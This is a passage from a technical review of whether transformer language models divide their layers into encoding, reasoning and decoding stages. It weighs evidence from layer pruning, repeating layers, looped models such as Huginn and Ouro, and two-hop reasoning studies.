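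Healing, or further training after layers are removed, also weakens any conclusion about the original format, because the remaining layers can adapt to their new inputs. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), removing a random 25% of layers did about as well after healing as removing carefully chosen ones. But at 50%, the models kept 42.2% of normalised performance when the researchers chose layers by their effect on accuracy, 31.2% when they used cosine similarity and 20.5% when they chose at random.

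### The curse of depth

The deep layers may be easy to remove because most models normalise the input to each layer but add its output to the original, unnormalised hidden state. A hidden state with a larger norm therefore doesn't lead to a larger update. As the hidden state grows, each layer changes it proportionally less and comes closer to the identity, returning almost exactly what it receives.

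*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives how the residual stream grows with depth. If each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L. The next layer would need an output of length about √L to overwrite that sum. After 64 layers, this is eight times the length of a typical update.

*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) uses the term "curse of depth" for the rapid growth in the size and variance of the hidden state caused by combining residual connections with normalisation before each component. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) measured the variance of each layer's output in models of different depths and found that it accumulates through the stack. The outputs of the attention and MLP blocks themselves grew only moderately, so the hidden state grows faster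 than the individual updates added to it.

This is a good explanation for why distances between deep layers are small. In the earlier example of a stack without stages, where every layer adds one equally strong feature, the cosine between the hidden states after layers k and m is also √(k/m). By the pruning formula, the distance between layers 10 and 20 is 0.25, and the distance between layers 70 and 80 is about 0.12. The formula would therefore select the deeper block for removal, even though both blocks add the same amount to the final hidden state.

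Gromov and colleagues point out that the deeper block would also be safer to remove because fewer layers remain to pass on the error. But both reasons for the deep layers' robustness could hold even if the model had not finished a middle stage. A small change to the hidden state can also still be important. In Claude, directions that explained little of the variance determined the answers to two-step questions.

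One proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides each layer's normalised input by the square root of its layer number to slow the stream's growth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this concentrates computation in earlier layers, although it should make late layers contribute more if the stream's growth is the main reason they contribute little. *IMU-1* (2026) suggests that the remedy may help more in deeper models, but *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that performance with it got worse beyond 96 layers.

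LayerRoPE also trained ordinary models with normalisation before each component, and their error kept falling as depth increased up to 256 layers. This design can therefore use more layers than the 32 to 80 in the pruned models, at least under the conditions of that experiment. The curse of depth also predicts that layers gradually become less important with depth, which doesn't explain why removing the final layer hurts performance so much, or why removing a single middle layer makes performance on some tasks collapse.

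### Which tasks suffer

If each middle layer did little, removing one should barely reduce performance on any task. This is roughly true for tasks that test knowledge and common sense. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.3. Removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference, and sometimes raised accuracy slightly.

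Removing layers harms mathematics and programming much more than some other tasks. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing certain single layers sharply lowered scores on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and a code-writing test, while news summaries stayed about as good. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing one or two layers can make performance on long reasoning tasks collapse even when scores on knowledge tests hold steady.

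These results are evidence against the idea that the middle layers do little, but they don't show that the missing layers perform reasoning, because small errors have more chances to matter in a long answer. Suppose the altered model agrees with the original at 95% of positions, the top of the range in Lad and colleagues' experiments, and that disagreements are independent. A one-token answer would then match the original 95% of the time, a 20-token answer 36% of the time, and a 100-token answer less than 1% of the time. Many of the changed tokens would be harmless in a summary, but one wrong digit can make a calculation wrong.

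Sun and colleagues' benchmarks partly avoid this problem. Under most of their changes, scores fell most steeply on GSM8K and ARC, a set of science exam questions. ARC is multiple choice, so errors can't build up over a long answer. Sun and colleagues conclude that some reasoning depends on the order of the layers within a single pass. But ARC also tests scientific knowledge, and its losses may reflect that.

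With some of its middle layers running in parallel, Llama2-7B set up a shopping problem from GSM8K correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50, and 42 × 3 as 142 instead of 126. The order of the middle layers therefore seems to have mattered for the arithmetic itself. This fits the sequence of intermediate values that researchers observed in Claude's layers.

The division between knowledge and reasoning tasks is less clear than the papers suggest. Gromov and colleagues list HellaSwag with GSM8K as a reasoning task that any amount of pruning harms, whereas Sun and colleagues list it among the "semantic" tasks that tolerate changes of order. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* found that the positions of the sensitive layers also differ between Qwen and Mistral models and between tasks. If a layer matters greatly for code but not for summaries, it and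 its neighbours can't all be doing the same computation, although they may still share a format.

### Running a block twice

Deleting a layer tests whether a model can do without it. Repeating layers is a harder test, because they must handle a hidden state that has already been through them. Ng got the idea of repeating layers partly from Goliath-120b, a model that a hobbyist assembled in 2023 from 16-layer slices of two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 70B. The model worked even though the slices overlapped, which meant that the output of layer 15 in one version went into layer 8 of the other.

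In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) then searched Qwen2-72B for a block of layers worth repeating. In his notation, (i, j) means the model runs up to layer j − 1, jumps back to layer i and continues to the end, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. He scored all 3,241 possibilities, including the unaltered model, on 16 hard arithmetic questions and on scenarios from EQ-Bench, which asks for numerical ratings of the emotions a character would feel. The model had to answer the arithmetic questions without writing out any steps.

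The best choice was (45, 52), which repeats seven of the 80 layers. Ng applied it to a fine-tuned version of the model, which then reached first place on a public leaderboard for open models. He had not used the leaderboard's six benchmarks in his search:

| Benchmark | Score with repeated layers | Change reported by Ng | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
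| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

The changes in points are calculated by treating Ng's percentages as relative to the old scores, which is the only way the six rows agree with his average. The gain was therefore about one point on average, mostly from two benchmarks. Testing on new benchmarks is a strength of the experiment, but Ng gives no error bars, the post has not been peer reviewed, and he compares one altered model with one original.

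Ng also found that repeating a single layer of Qwen2-72B almost always made the model worse. He infers that the middle layers contain "circuits" of several layers that work only as whole units. In GLM-4.7, repeating a block that started at layer 35 helped with maths only if the block ended within a narrow range of layers. These observations would fit a middle stage whose layers share a common format but perform different steps in sequence.

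The second study, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, complicates this. Ng searched Qwen3.5-27B with 16 maths questions and 16 emotional scenarios, then tested 397 of the leading configurations on larger sets of 120 and 139. No configuration he tested was both smaller and better than these four:

| Block | Layers that run twice | Extra computation | Maths gain | EQ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (33, 34) | 33 | 1.6% | +0.018 | +0.095 |
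| (31, 34) | 31 to 33 | 4.7% | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| (30, 35) | 30 to 34 | 7.8% | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| (26, 34) | 26 to 33 | 12.5% | +0.028 | +0.101 |

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Repeating layer 33 alone produced 94% of the largest EQ gain. Ng still describes layers 30 to 34 as a core unit that performs a complete reasoning operation, but if these layers worked only as a whole, repeating one of them should not produce most of the gain.

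The maths gains are small enough to be due to chance. If a typical question's score moved up or down by 0.25, the standard error over 120 questions would be 0.25/√120, or about 0.023, which is roughly the size of the gains. Ng searched on different questions, but he used the larger sets to pick the best of 397 configurations. If their scores were independent, luck alone would tend to put the highest about three standard errors above its true value. This upward bias is probably smaller in practice because the configurations resemble one another.

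The EQ gains are too large to dismiss in this way, but there are other reasons to doubt them. In the search with 16 scenarios, no repeat of a single layer improved the EQ score by more than 0.013, but on the 139 scenarios, repeating layer 33 improved it by 0.095. Either the small set was a poor predictor of results on the larger one, or something else differed between the runs. The model also answers with ratings on a numerical scale, so it could score better by using the scale differently, without understanding the situation any better.

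### Replications and failures

Attempts to repeat Ng's result have had mixed success. In *One Layer, +12%*, a hobbyist at Austin's Nerdy Things tested all 667 configurations of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Repeating layer 21 alone raised the combined score by 12%, and 14 of 35 single-layer repeats beat the original model. If single-layer repeats only added noise to the score, about half would be expected to beat the original. The tests used Ng's 32 small search questions, with no separate validation set.

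The post describes clear encoding, reasoning and decoding regions, and reports that repeating layers 30 and above produces garbage. Yet its best overall configuration is (14, 36), which runs the model to its last layer, then repeats everything from layer 14 onward. This configuration should have been among the worst if the late layers had converted the hidden state into a format that the middle layers could not use.

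*CircuitProbe* (2026) found gains in small models and losses in large ones on a 250-question benchmark. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models of up to 3 billion parameters improved by between 0.4%, which is one extra right answer, and 4.8%. Models with 7 billion or more got worse by 1.6% to 5.6%, although they improved on narrower reasoning tests. Ng expected the opposite, that larger models, with more clearly separated stages, would benefit more.

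Sun and colleagues ran layers of Llama2-7B two or three times and never did better than the unaltered model. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeats a range of layers in frozen models but uses interpolation to keep the hidden state stable, and treats each pass as another step of iterative refinement. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports gains from repeating middle blocks in models that grew deeper during training, unlike ordinary models such as Ng's.

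Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test, in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They searched six models for "programs" that skip some blocks and repeat others, using maths problems at five levels of difficulty. For each model and level, they picked one program on validation questions and tried it on 500 test questions. The programs clearly helped only Qwen3-32B, whose accuracy on the second-easiest level rose from 51.6% to 62.0%. Even that gain arose because the altered model gave its answer before a 50-token limit cut it off.

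Westerhoff and colleagues reported much higher accuracy when they let the program vary by question. For 88.5% of questions on the easiest level, they found a program that led Qwen3-8B to the right answer, compared with 48.2% for the usual order. But this search has access to the right answers and tries many programs, so some of its successes could be due to chance. A hundred independent attempts with a 2% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

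A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts. Five fixed programs together solved 43% of the test questions on average, while five randomly sampled answers from the unaltered model solved 37%. So running layers in a different order produces some useful variety. Programs were also about 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer if it was close to the right one than if it was unrelated. This suggests they mostly adjust a nearly finished answer and seldom add a new step of reasoning.

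Westerhoff and colleagues set out to reproduce an earlier study that had reported gains from a small network that chose a program for each question. They found that the gains came from correcting the format of the answers, and that a single fixed program did this better. Lad and colleagues observed that running each layer of a five-layer block twice lowered the entropy of the final prediction when the block was in the second half of the stack. Benchmark scores improved for blocks at relative depths of 0.8 to 0.9, and they attribute this improvement to clearer predictions.

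That last result also shows that late layers can tolerate repetition. Lad and colleagues run the layers in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7, so each layer's output goes through that layer a second time. Ng's version would run the same block as 5-6-7-5-6-7, which sends layer 7's output back to layer 5. Damage from repeating a long late block may therefore come from this jump back, so it doesn't establish that the late layers have their own format.

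### Repeating and deleting the same block

Comparing repetition with deletion of the same block helps separate the explanations. If the block's update is multiplied by a factor s, then s = 0 deletes the block and s = 1 leaves it unchanged. Training can adjust the size of the update through the weights, so the average error on training text should be close to its minimum at s = 1. If a second pass adds the same vector again, repetition corresponds to s = 2. Deletion and repetition then do about equal harm if the error rises symmetrically on either side of its minimum. A block that contributes little should tolerate both, while a block that contributes a lot and can process its own output may tolerate repetition much better than deletion.

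Westerhoff and colleagues compared deleting and repeating every contiguous block of layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, using questions from six subject areas of MMLU-Pro. Deletion was harmful up to about layer 25 but made little difference beyond it. Repeating a well-chosen middle block, layers 18 to 22, improved accuracy slightly.

The result for the middle layers fits a shared format better than the idea that these layers do little, because they contribute something the model needs and at least some of them can process their own output. The result for the late layers fits redundancy or small effects, at least on this test, where the model only has to pick a letter. But Westerhoff and colleagues report these results for one model on one benchmark, and the best block was chosen from hundreds. In their later tests on maths, a fixed program gave Qwen3-8B no consistent advantage. The evidence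 that middle blocks tolerate repetition is therefore stronger than the evidence that they benefit from it.

The sharpest change was at layer 6. Repeating or deleting a block that included layers on both sides of it ruined accuracy. Comparing layers by their distributions over output tokens showed the same boundary, and most of the successful programs for maths left the surrounding layers unchanged. An encoding stage would produce such a sharp boundary because its conversion has to happen exactly once, whereas gradual growth of the residual stream wouldn't.

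Deleting a layer that creates the very long vector at the first token would also hurt accuracy. Without that vector, the attention sinks in the middle layers would probably disappear, and every later layer would receive an unfamiliar input even if the format of the words themselves had not changed. One test is to delete the early block but copy in the first token's hidden state from a normal run. If accuracy recovered, the boundary at layer 6 would have little to do with translating the input.

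## Does the middle do more work on harder problems?

If the middle layers are where a model computes, problems with more steps should use more of them. Within one forward pass, information only moves up the stack, so a step that needs an earlier step's result has to happen higher up. A ten-step problem should finish deeper than a two-step problem, or start earlier, unless the model has learned a shortcut. A model that used the same layers in the same way for every input could still have a middle stage, but that stage would look more like a fixed routine than reasoning.

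### What later layers and later tokens take from each layer

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed. Write u(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) for what layer l normally adds to the residual stream, and ū(l) for what it adds when the model skips an earlier layer s. The effect of s on l is

effect(s, l) = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

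They took the largest value over all positions and prompts, because a late layer might matter only for a rare, deep computation. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. This isolates how later tokens depend on the layer's output at earlier positions.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers a great deal, much more than skipping one in the second half, although both altered the current output about equally. Skipping a second-half layer barely affected later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. The logit lens readings also begin to approach the final prediction about halfway through the model.

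A decoding stage should have this profile, since it works on predicting the next token. Part of the decline is automatic, because a layer can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, so the last layer can't affect them at all. But halfway up an 80-layer model, 40 layers can still pass information on, so this limit doesn't explain why the effect is already so small there.

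Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers each adjust the prediction separately and don't build on one another. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic in Claude Opus 4.5, where successive intermediate values mattered at successive depths beyond 0.7. But the models and tasks differ, as the skipping experiments used ten written-out maths problems.

### Whether more steps take more layers

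To test for adaptive depth directly, Csordás and colleagues reduced each layer's effect on later tokens to one number, e(l), and calculated a depth score:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance, so it rises if a model relies more on its later layers. With 20 examples per level, the score didn't rise with difficulty across the five levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of facts that MQuAKE questions require in sequence.

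But an average can miss the change they were looking for. Suppose an easy problem draws equally on layers 20 to 40 and a hard one equally on layers 10 to 50. Both score 30, although the hard problem uses almost twice as many layers. Curth and colleagues also point out that the scores average over all the tokens of an answer. If the answer spells out a solution, each token may need only one step, however hard the whole problem is.

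Csordás and colleagues also tested individual prompts by replacing the hidden state at one position and layer with an uninformative average and checking whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, every number in the prompt mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and hardly at all after that. If the model worked through the steps in order, the numbers for the later steps should have mattered until later layers. But this test shows only how long the model needs a number at its original position. Attention could copy all the numbers to the last position by the middle layers, and the model could then do the steps there in order.

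Their linear maps from a shallow Qwen model to a deep one suggest that the deep model does a similar computation in smaller steps, rather than adding new kinds of computation. If it did something new, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the shallow model. Instead, as noted earlier, layers at the same relative depth matched best.

This is reasonable evidence about most of the hidden state but weaker evidence about reasoning. A map can predict a vector well and still miss small components, like those that often determined Claude's answers to two-step questions. A deep model could use its extra layers to write such components with little effect on the map's overall fit.

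### Family stories with two to ten links

The study by Curth and colleagues controls difficulty much more closely. Each prompt is a family story that stops before the answer. For example, a story might say that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, then end with "Elizabeth is Michael's". The next token should be "daughter". The stories contain 2 to 10 relations and no distracting details, with 100 stories for each length. Each of the 14 possible answers is a single token, so the model can't write out intermediate steps.

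The pretrained models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had 117 million to 14 billion parameters. Under the logit lens, words for family relationships became highly probable about two-thirds of the way through every model. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length, but these models did poorly on the task, so there was little successful reasoning to observe. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B Qwen models, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones.

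The delay is consistent with longer chains needing more layers, but it could also reflect lower confidence. A lens shows the layer at which the right answer first ranks above the alternatives. If a long story leaves the model less certain, that will happen at a later layer even if the same layers do the same computation.

Curth and colleagues therefore also used activation patching. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and copied single hidden states from the original story into the changed one. Copying the state at the changed word restores the original answer only in layers before the word's information has moved to later positions. Copying the state at the final position restores it only in layers after the information has arrived there. In longer stories, information tended to leave the changed word at an earlier layer. It also reached the final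 position earlier on average, though not in stories with more varied relations.

Pretrained models seem to handle a longer chain partly by starting earlier. An earlier start doesn't count as extra work in the depth score, which might even fall. The effect is modest, though, and the patching results come from at most 30 stories per condition.

Training on the task made the effect clearer. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by updating the whole model or by applying LoRA, which trains small additions to existing weight matrices, to attention only. Both kinds of model learned to solve new stories of up to ten relations and mixed information over more layers for longer chains. The correct answer also became readable at a later layer for harder stories, but only in the fully fine-tuned models.

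The LoRA models, like the original models, moved almost no meaning between words in their first layers. The fully trained models also used those layers for the family relations, and lost their ability to model ordinary text. This suggests that a model needs an encoding stage for general text but can give it up when its task no longer requires it. The result supports the early part of the stage hypothesis because it links the early layers' usual behaviour to the ability to model general text.

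Giving up that stage also made the fully trained models worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, which the LoRA models still solved. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models had learned to use all their layers for the story lengths they trained on, leaving none for longer stories.

Csordás and colleagues report a compatible result from small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic. Later steps of a calculation used deeper layers in these models, but fine-tuning Llama mostly failed to produce the same pattern. They checked only four examples in this way. The effect was larger when the models weren't trained to predict the question, whose numbers are unpredictable. Transformers can evidently learn to adapt the depth they use to the problem, but they learn to do this only a little in ordinary pretraining.

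### When the second step comes too late

A model can recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and from him to Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata and removed those a model could answer by a shortcut, such as naming Yoko Ono when asked only for "the spouse of Imagine". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering each half correctly on its own.

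To find the depth of each step, they inserted a hidden state into another prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. The table gives the average first layer at which this worked on correctly answered questions. Its last column gives the share of incorrectly answered questions that they could fix with a method described below.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity readable at "Imagine" | Answer readable at the last position | Failures repaired |
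|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

The steps come in the expected order in all six models. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the end of "Imagine" to the last position, seven layers at a time. With this and their other tests, they detected information passing between the two positions in most cases, mainly in the middle layers.

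The layer numbers are less reliable than the order, however. They are probably too early, because the hidden state goes through more layers in the new prompt, where a state that represents only "the spouse of John Lennon" could come to represent Yoko Ono. Reading the answer directly from what each MLP adds puts it much later, at about layer 25 in Llama 2 7B.

Biran and colleagues argue that models fail some two-step questions because they finish the first step too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second. To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the model from there. This "back-patching" lets the model use its earlier layers again. It corrected 36% to 62% of the failures when applied at the last position.

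Those figures count a question as repaired if any choice of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 ways to send a state from a later layer to an earlier one, so some successes could be due to chance. The bridge entity also does not consistently appear later when the model fails. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 11.9 on average for failed questions and 8.9 for correctly answered ones, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier for failed questions.

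A shortage of layers is also an unlikely explanation for Llama 3 70B, which has about 50 layers left when the answer first becomes readable. The facts available in those layers may matter more than the number of layers. If a fact is available only in the lower layers, a shared format higher up won't help the model look it up. Back-patching results give some support to a shared format, since early layers can often use a state from much later in the stack. But the same results count against a middle stage in which any layer can perform any step.

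### A core that runs up to 32 times

One way to make the same knowledge available at every step is to run the same layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model for this from scratch. Huginn, as they call it, has an input block P of two layers, a core R of four and an output block C of two. For an input text x and r loops, it computes

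e = P(x)

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s(r))

The starting state s(0) is random, and the core receives the encoded input e again on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which uses both the current guess and the problem's data at each step. During training, they varied the number of loops randomly, with an average of 32. At 32 loops, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has weights for only eight.

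The benefit of extra loops depended on the task. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of science facts, accuracy was 47% with one loop, 85% with four and 94% with 16, after which it levelled off. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, accuracy was no better than guessing with four loops and rose to 38% with 32. On GSM8K, the model got nothing right with one loop and 35% with 32. ARC-Challenge accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, and after about 32 when it contained 25 or more.

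Geiping and colleagues also trained the same architecture with a single pass through the core, and compared the two models after 180 billion tokens. They report that looping helps more on harder tasks, such as ARC-Challenge, than on SciQ. The looped model did score much higher on maths in relative terms, at 9.0% against 1.8%, but its advantage was 7.4 points on SciQ and only 2.2 on ARC-Challenge. It also does far more computation per token, with 132 layer passes against eight, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of this layout from the benefit of more processing.

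The number of loops a token needs doesn't simply follow difficulty either. In one experiment, the model stopped looping when its prediction barely changed between loops. It stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios. Many tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict, while a moral question may have several plausible continuations. The number of loops seems to depend on how long a prediction takes to settle, which only partly reflects how much reasoning it requires.

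Geiping and colleagues based the layout on research on ordinary transformers, including the findings that middle layers tolerate reordering and early layers assemble words. Huginn's success therefore shows that the division is workable, but it can't independently confirm those findings. A model built with a core also may not learn to use it. In an earlier training run, a version of the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and it predicted equally well with one loop or 32.

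### Choosing which layers of an existing model to loop

Evidence from a model first trained without loops is more relevant to ordinary transformers. In *Encode, Think, Decode*, Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025) took OLMo 2 1B, a 16-layer model, after its main training phase and added loops during the final phase. This phase used 50 billion tokens, 1.25% as many as the main phase. They kept the same data and settings and added no parameters.

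They chose which layers to repeat by measuring the angle between the hidden states before and after each layer. From the input upward, the angles shrink quickly at first and then slowly. An algorithm that finds the bend in such a curve placed it at layer 7. The same procedure, run backwards from the output, assigned the last five layers to decoding. That left four layers in the middle.

Gromov and colleagues used similar angles to choose which layers to prune, but Koishekenov and colleagues argue that layers with small angles may still be important for reasoning. The angles also shrink because the residual stream grows, so a bend in this curve doesn't by itself mark a boundary between kinds of work.

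They trained a separate model for each number of loops, with these scores:

| Tasks | No repeat | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 37.6 | 38.1 | 37.6 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 52.2 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| Common sense | 65.3 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
| Exams in many subjects | 45.0 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 50.2 | 50.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 33.0 | 33.5 |
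| GSM8K | 44.1 | 51.1 | 54.4 | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| MATH | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The flat scores for factual knowledge and the steady rise on GSM8K fit the idea that the loop adds reasoning steps without adding facts. The other results fit it less well. Koishekenov and colleagues rank BIG-Bench Hard as the second most demanding group, yet its score rose by only 1.7 points, compared with 6.3 for reading comprehension. Their headline gain of 36% on MATH is a rise from 4.6 to 6.2 with three loops, and the score fell below the original with four or five.

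In an adaptive version, a small trained component determined after each loop whether to run another for a given token, up to a limit of ten. On two reading tests, DROP and OpenBookQA, this version did better than a model with five fixed loops while using fewer loops on average. On the other reported tasks, it did about as well as a fixed model with a similar number of loops. Varying the number of loops by token therefore saves computation in some cases but rarely improves the answers.

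In the most informative comparison, Koishekenov and colleagues repeated a block of four layers once, starting it at different depths. The block they had chosen, layers 8 to 11, was best for mathematics. Starting two layers earlier gave similar results on most other tasks. Reading comprehension improved most when they repeated layers 4 to 7, which their method assigns to the encoder. The best place to add computation depends on the task, as we would expect if the layers' functions change gradually with depth, and some of the useful computation happens outside the block they chose.

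### Looping the whole stack

If stages matter in a trained model, repeating everything should work less well than repeating the middle, because each new loop would feed a state prepared for output into layers that expect tokens. Koishekenov and colleagues compared both arrangements and a third, which leaves out only the first two and last two layers:

| Layers that repeat | Times they run | Total layer passes | Reading comprehension | Exams in many subjects | Maths average |
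|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16 | 52.2 | 45.0 | 24.3 |
| Middle 12 | 2 | 28 | 56.4 | 47.6 | 29.3 |
| Middle 4 | 4 | 28 | 57.8 | 50.2 | 29.6 |
| All 16 | 2 | 32 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 25.0 |
| Middle 4 | 5 | 32 | 58.5 | 50.6 | 30.5 |

Running the whole stack twice doubled the computation but gave almost no improvement. Leaving two layers at each end out of the loop recovered most of the gain from looping the chosen four layers. This comparison is better evidence that OLMo's end layers are specialised than the success of the four-layer loop, because it shows that extra computation alone isn't enough. It also suggests that the exact boundaries don't matter much, at least for maths, where the wide and narrow loops score nearly the same.

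But the short training phase favours loops that need little adjustment. OLMo learned its weights without loops, and looping the whole stack gives its first layer an unfamiliar input. The poor result reflects the format of OLMo's existing hidden states, so we can't infer from it whether a model that loops its whole stack from the beginning of training would do badly.

Csordás and colleagues tested such a design, MoEUT, which shares layers across depth, and found that it used more of its depth for later arithmetic steps than a standard transformer did. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 63% and the standard model 48% when neither was trained to predict the questions. When both were, MoEUT scored 36% and the standard model 41%. Sharing layers can therefore help with harder problems, but the training objective matters at least as much.

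### Stages within each loop

A looped model runs the same layers many times. It might encode in its first loops, compute in its middle loops and decode in its last, or it might go through all three stages in every loop. Blayney and colleagues compared four looped models to find out which, mainly on 256 questions from GSM8K.

They tracked how widely each layer spreads its attention. For the token at position i, with attention weights a(1) to a(i) on itself and earlier tokens, the score is

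mixing = −Σ a(j) log a(j) / log i

It is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when the attention is spread evenly. They averaged it over every position after the first. They also trained probes to find the layers whose hidden states best separate right from wrong answers, and used the logit lens to find where the answer becomes readable.

The stages mostly recurred within each loop. In a Llama model retrained to loop, the layers before the looped core performed the usual opening stage, the core repeated the middle stages, and the layers after it performed the closing stage. This division existed before the retraining, so it's weak evidence that looping creates one. Parcae, which was trained with loops from the start, went through a sequence of stages in each loop that resembled the sequence across the full depth of a comparable single-pass model. This sequence differed from the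 one in older models, and Blayney and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the architecture.

Huginn was the exception. Its pattern of mixing matched no ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues knew of, although its designers had given it separate input and output blocks. Its middle states also became more useful to the probes over roughly the first ten loops, so some of its progress is spread across loops. The researchers think Huginn's repeated normalisation suppresses the massive activations that the usual attention pattern depends on. When they prevented those activations in an ordinary model, its mixing stages changed too. The mixing score therefore partly measures a side effect of one very long vector, which need not reflect what the layers compute.

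Extra loops don't always add useful computation. If a core returns the state it received, every later loop repeats the same cycle. In Huginn, Parcae and the retrained Llama, the states quickly approached such a fixed cycle, with each layer settling at its own point. This keeps the models stable when they run for more loops than in training, but it also limits how much extra loops can contribute on a hard problem.

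The remaining model, Ouro, never settled. Its stages were consistent up to the number of loops it had trained on but drifted beyond that, and Blayney and colleagues cite tests in which its accuracy also fell. To check that instability was responsible, they trained small versions of Parcae in which one number, ρ, set how much of the old state carries over to the next loop. The stages and prediction error stayed steady far beyond the training maximum of 16 loops at ρ = 0.25, but at ρ = 1 the state kept growing, the stages drifted and the error rose.

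Ouro is still the most informative of the four about whether a division develops without being built in. It loops its entire stack and has no separate input or output layers, yet its mixing pattern within a loop resembles that of an ordinary Llama model. In later loops, the logit lens is accurate at the start, becomes less accurate in the early layers and improves again towards the end. The early layers seem to turn a nearly finished token prediction back into a form suited to further computation, even though they receive no new text.

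Ouro thus learned to convert in and out of token form in every loop, which uses some of its layers, even though it was free to divide its loops in any way. This supports the stage hypothesis more strongly than the success of Huginn or the retrained OLMo, because the designers of those models chose the division. But the result may depend on how Ouro was trained. If training rewarded a usable prediction after every loop, each loop would have to end in token form, and the next would have to begin by undoing it. Training the same model with a reward only after its final loop would show whether the conversions persist.

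## Do the measures place the boundaries at the same depth?

In most of the models discussed so far, researchers located the stages by picking the layer where a curve or heat map seemed to change. Two papers follow a written rule instead. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) tracks how the directions that a tuned lens relies on change from layer to layer. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) compares questions across languages and uses the resulting boundaries to decide which layers to train.

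The table compares their boundaries with others as relative depths. The early boundary is the end of the encoding stage or its nearest equivalent, and the late boundary is the start of decoding.

| Source | Model | Measure | Early | Late | How chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busigin and Pinter | Llama-2-7B | Swapped hidden states complete a split word | 0.1 to 0.2 | – | Threshold |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Classifier separates words from nonwords | 0.4 | – | Highest accuracy |
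| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Very long vector appears at the first token | 0.03 | – | By eye |
| Shao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Similarity across languages, then between neighbouring layers | 0.06 | 0.94 | Curvature rule, threshold |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2-7B Instruct | The same | 0.11 | 0.93 | The same |
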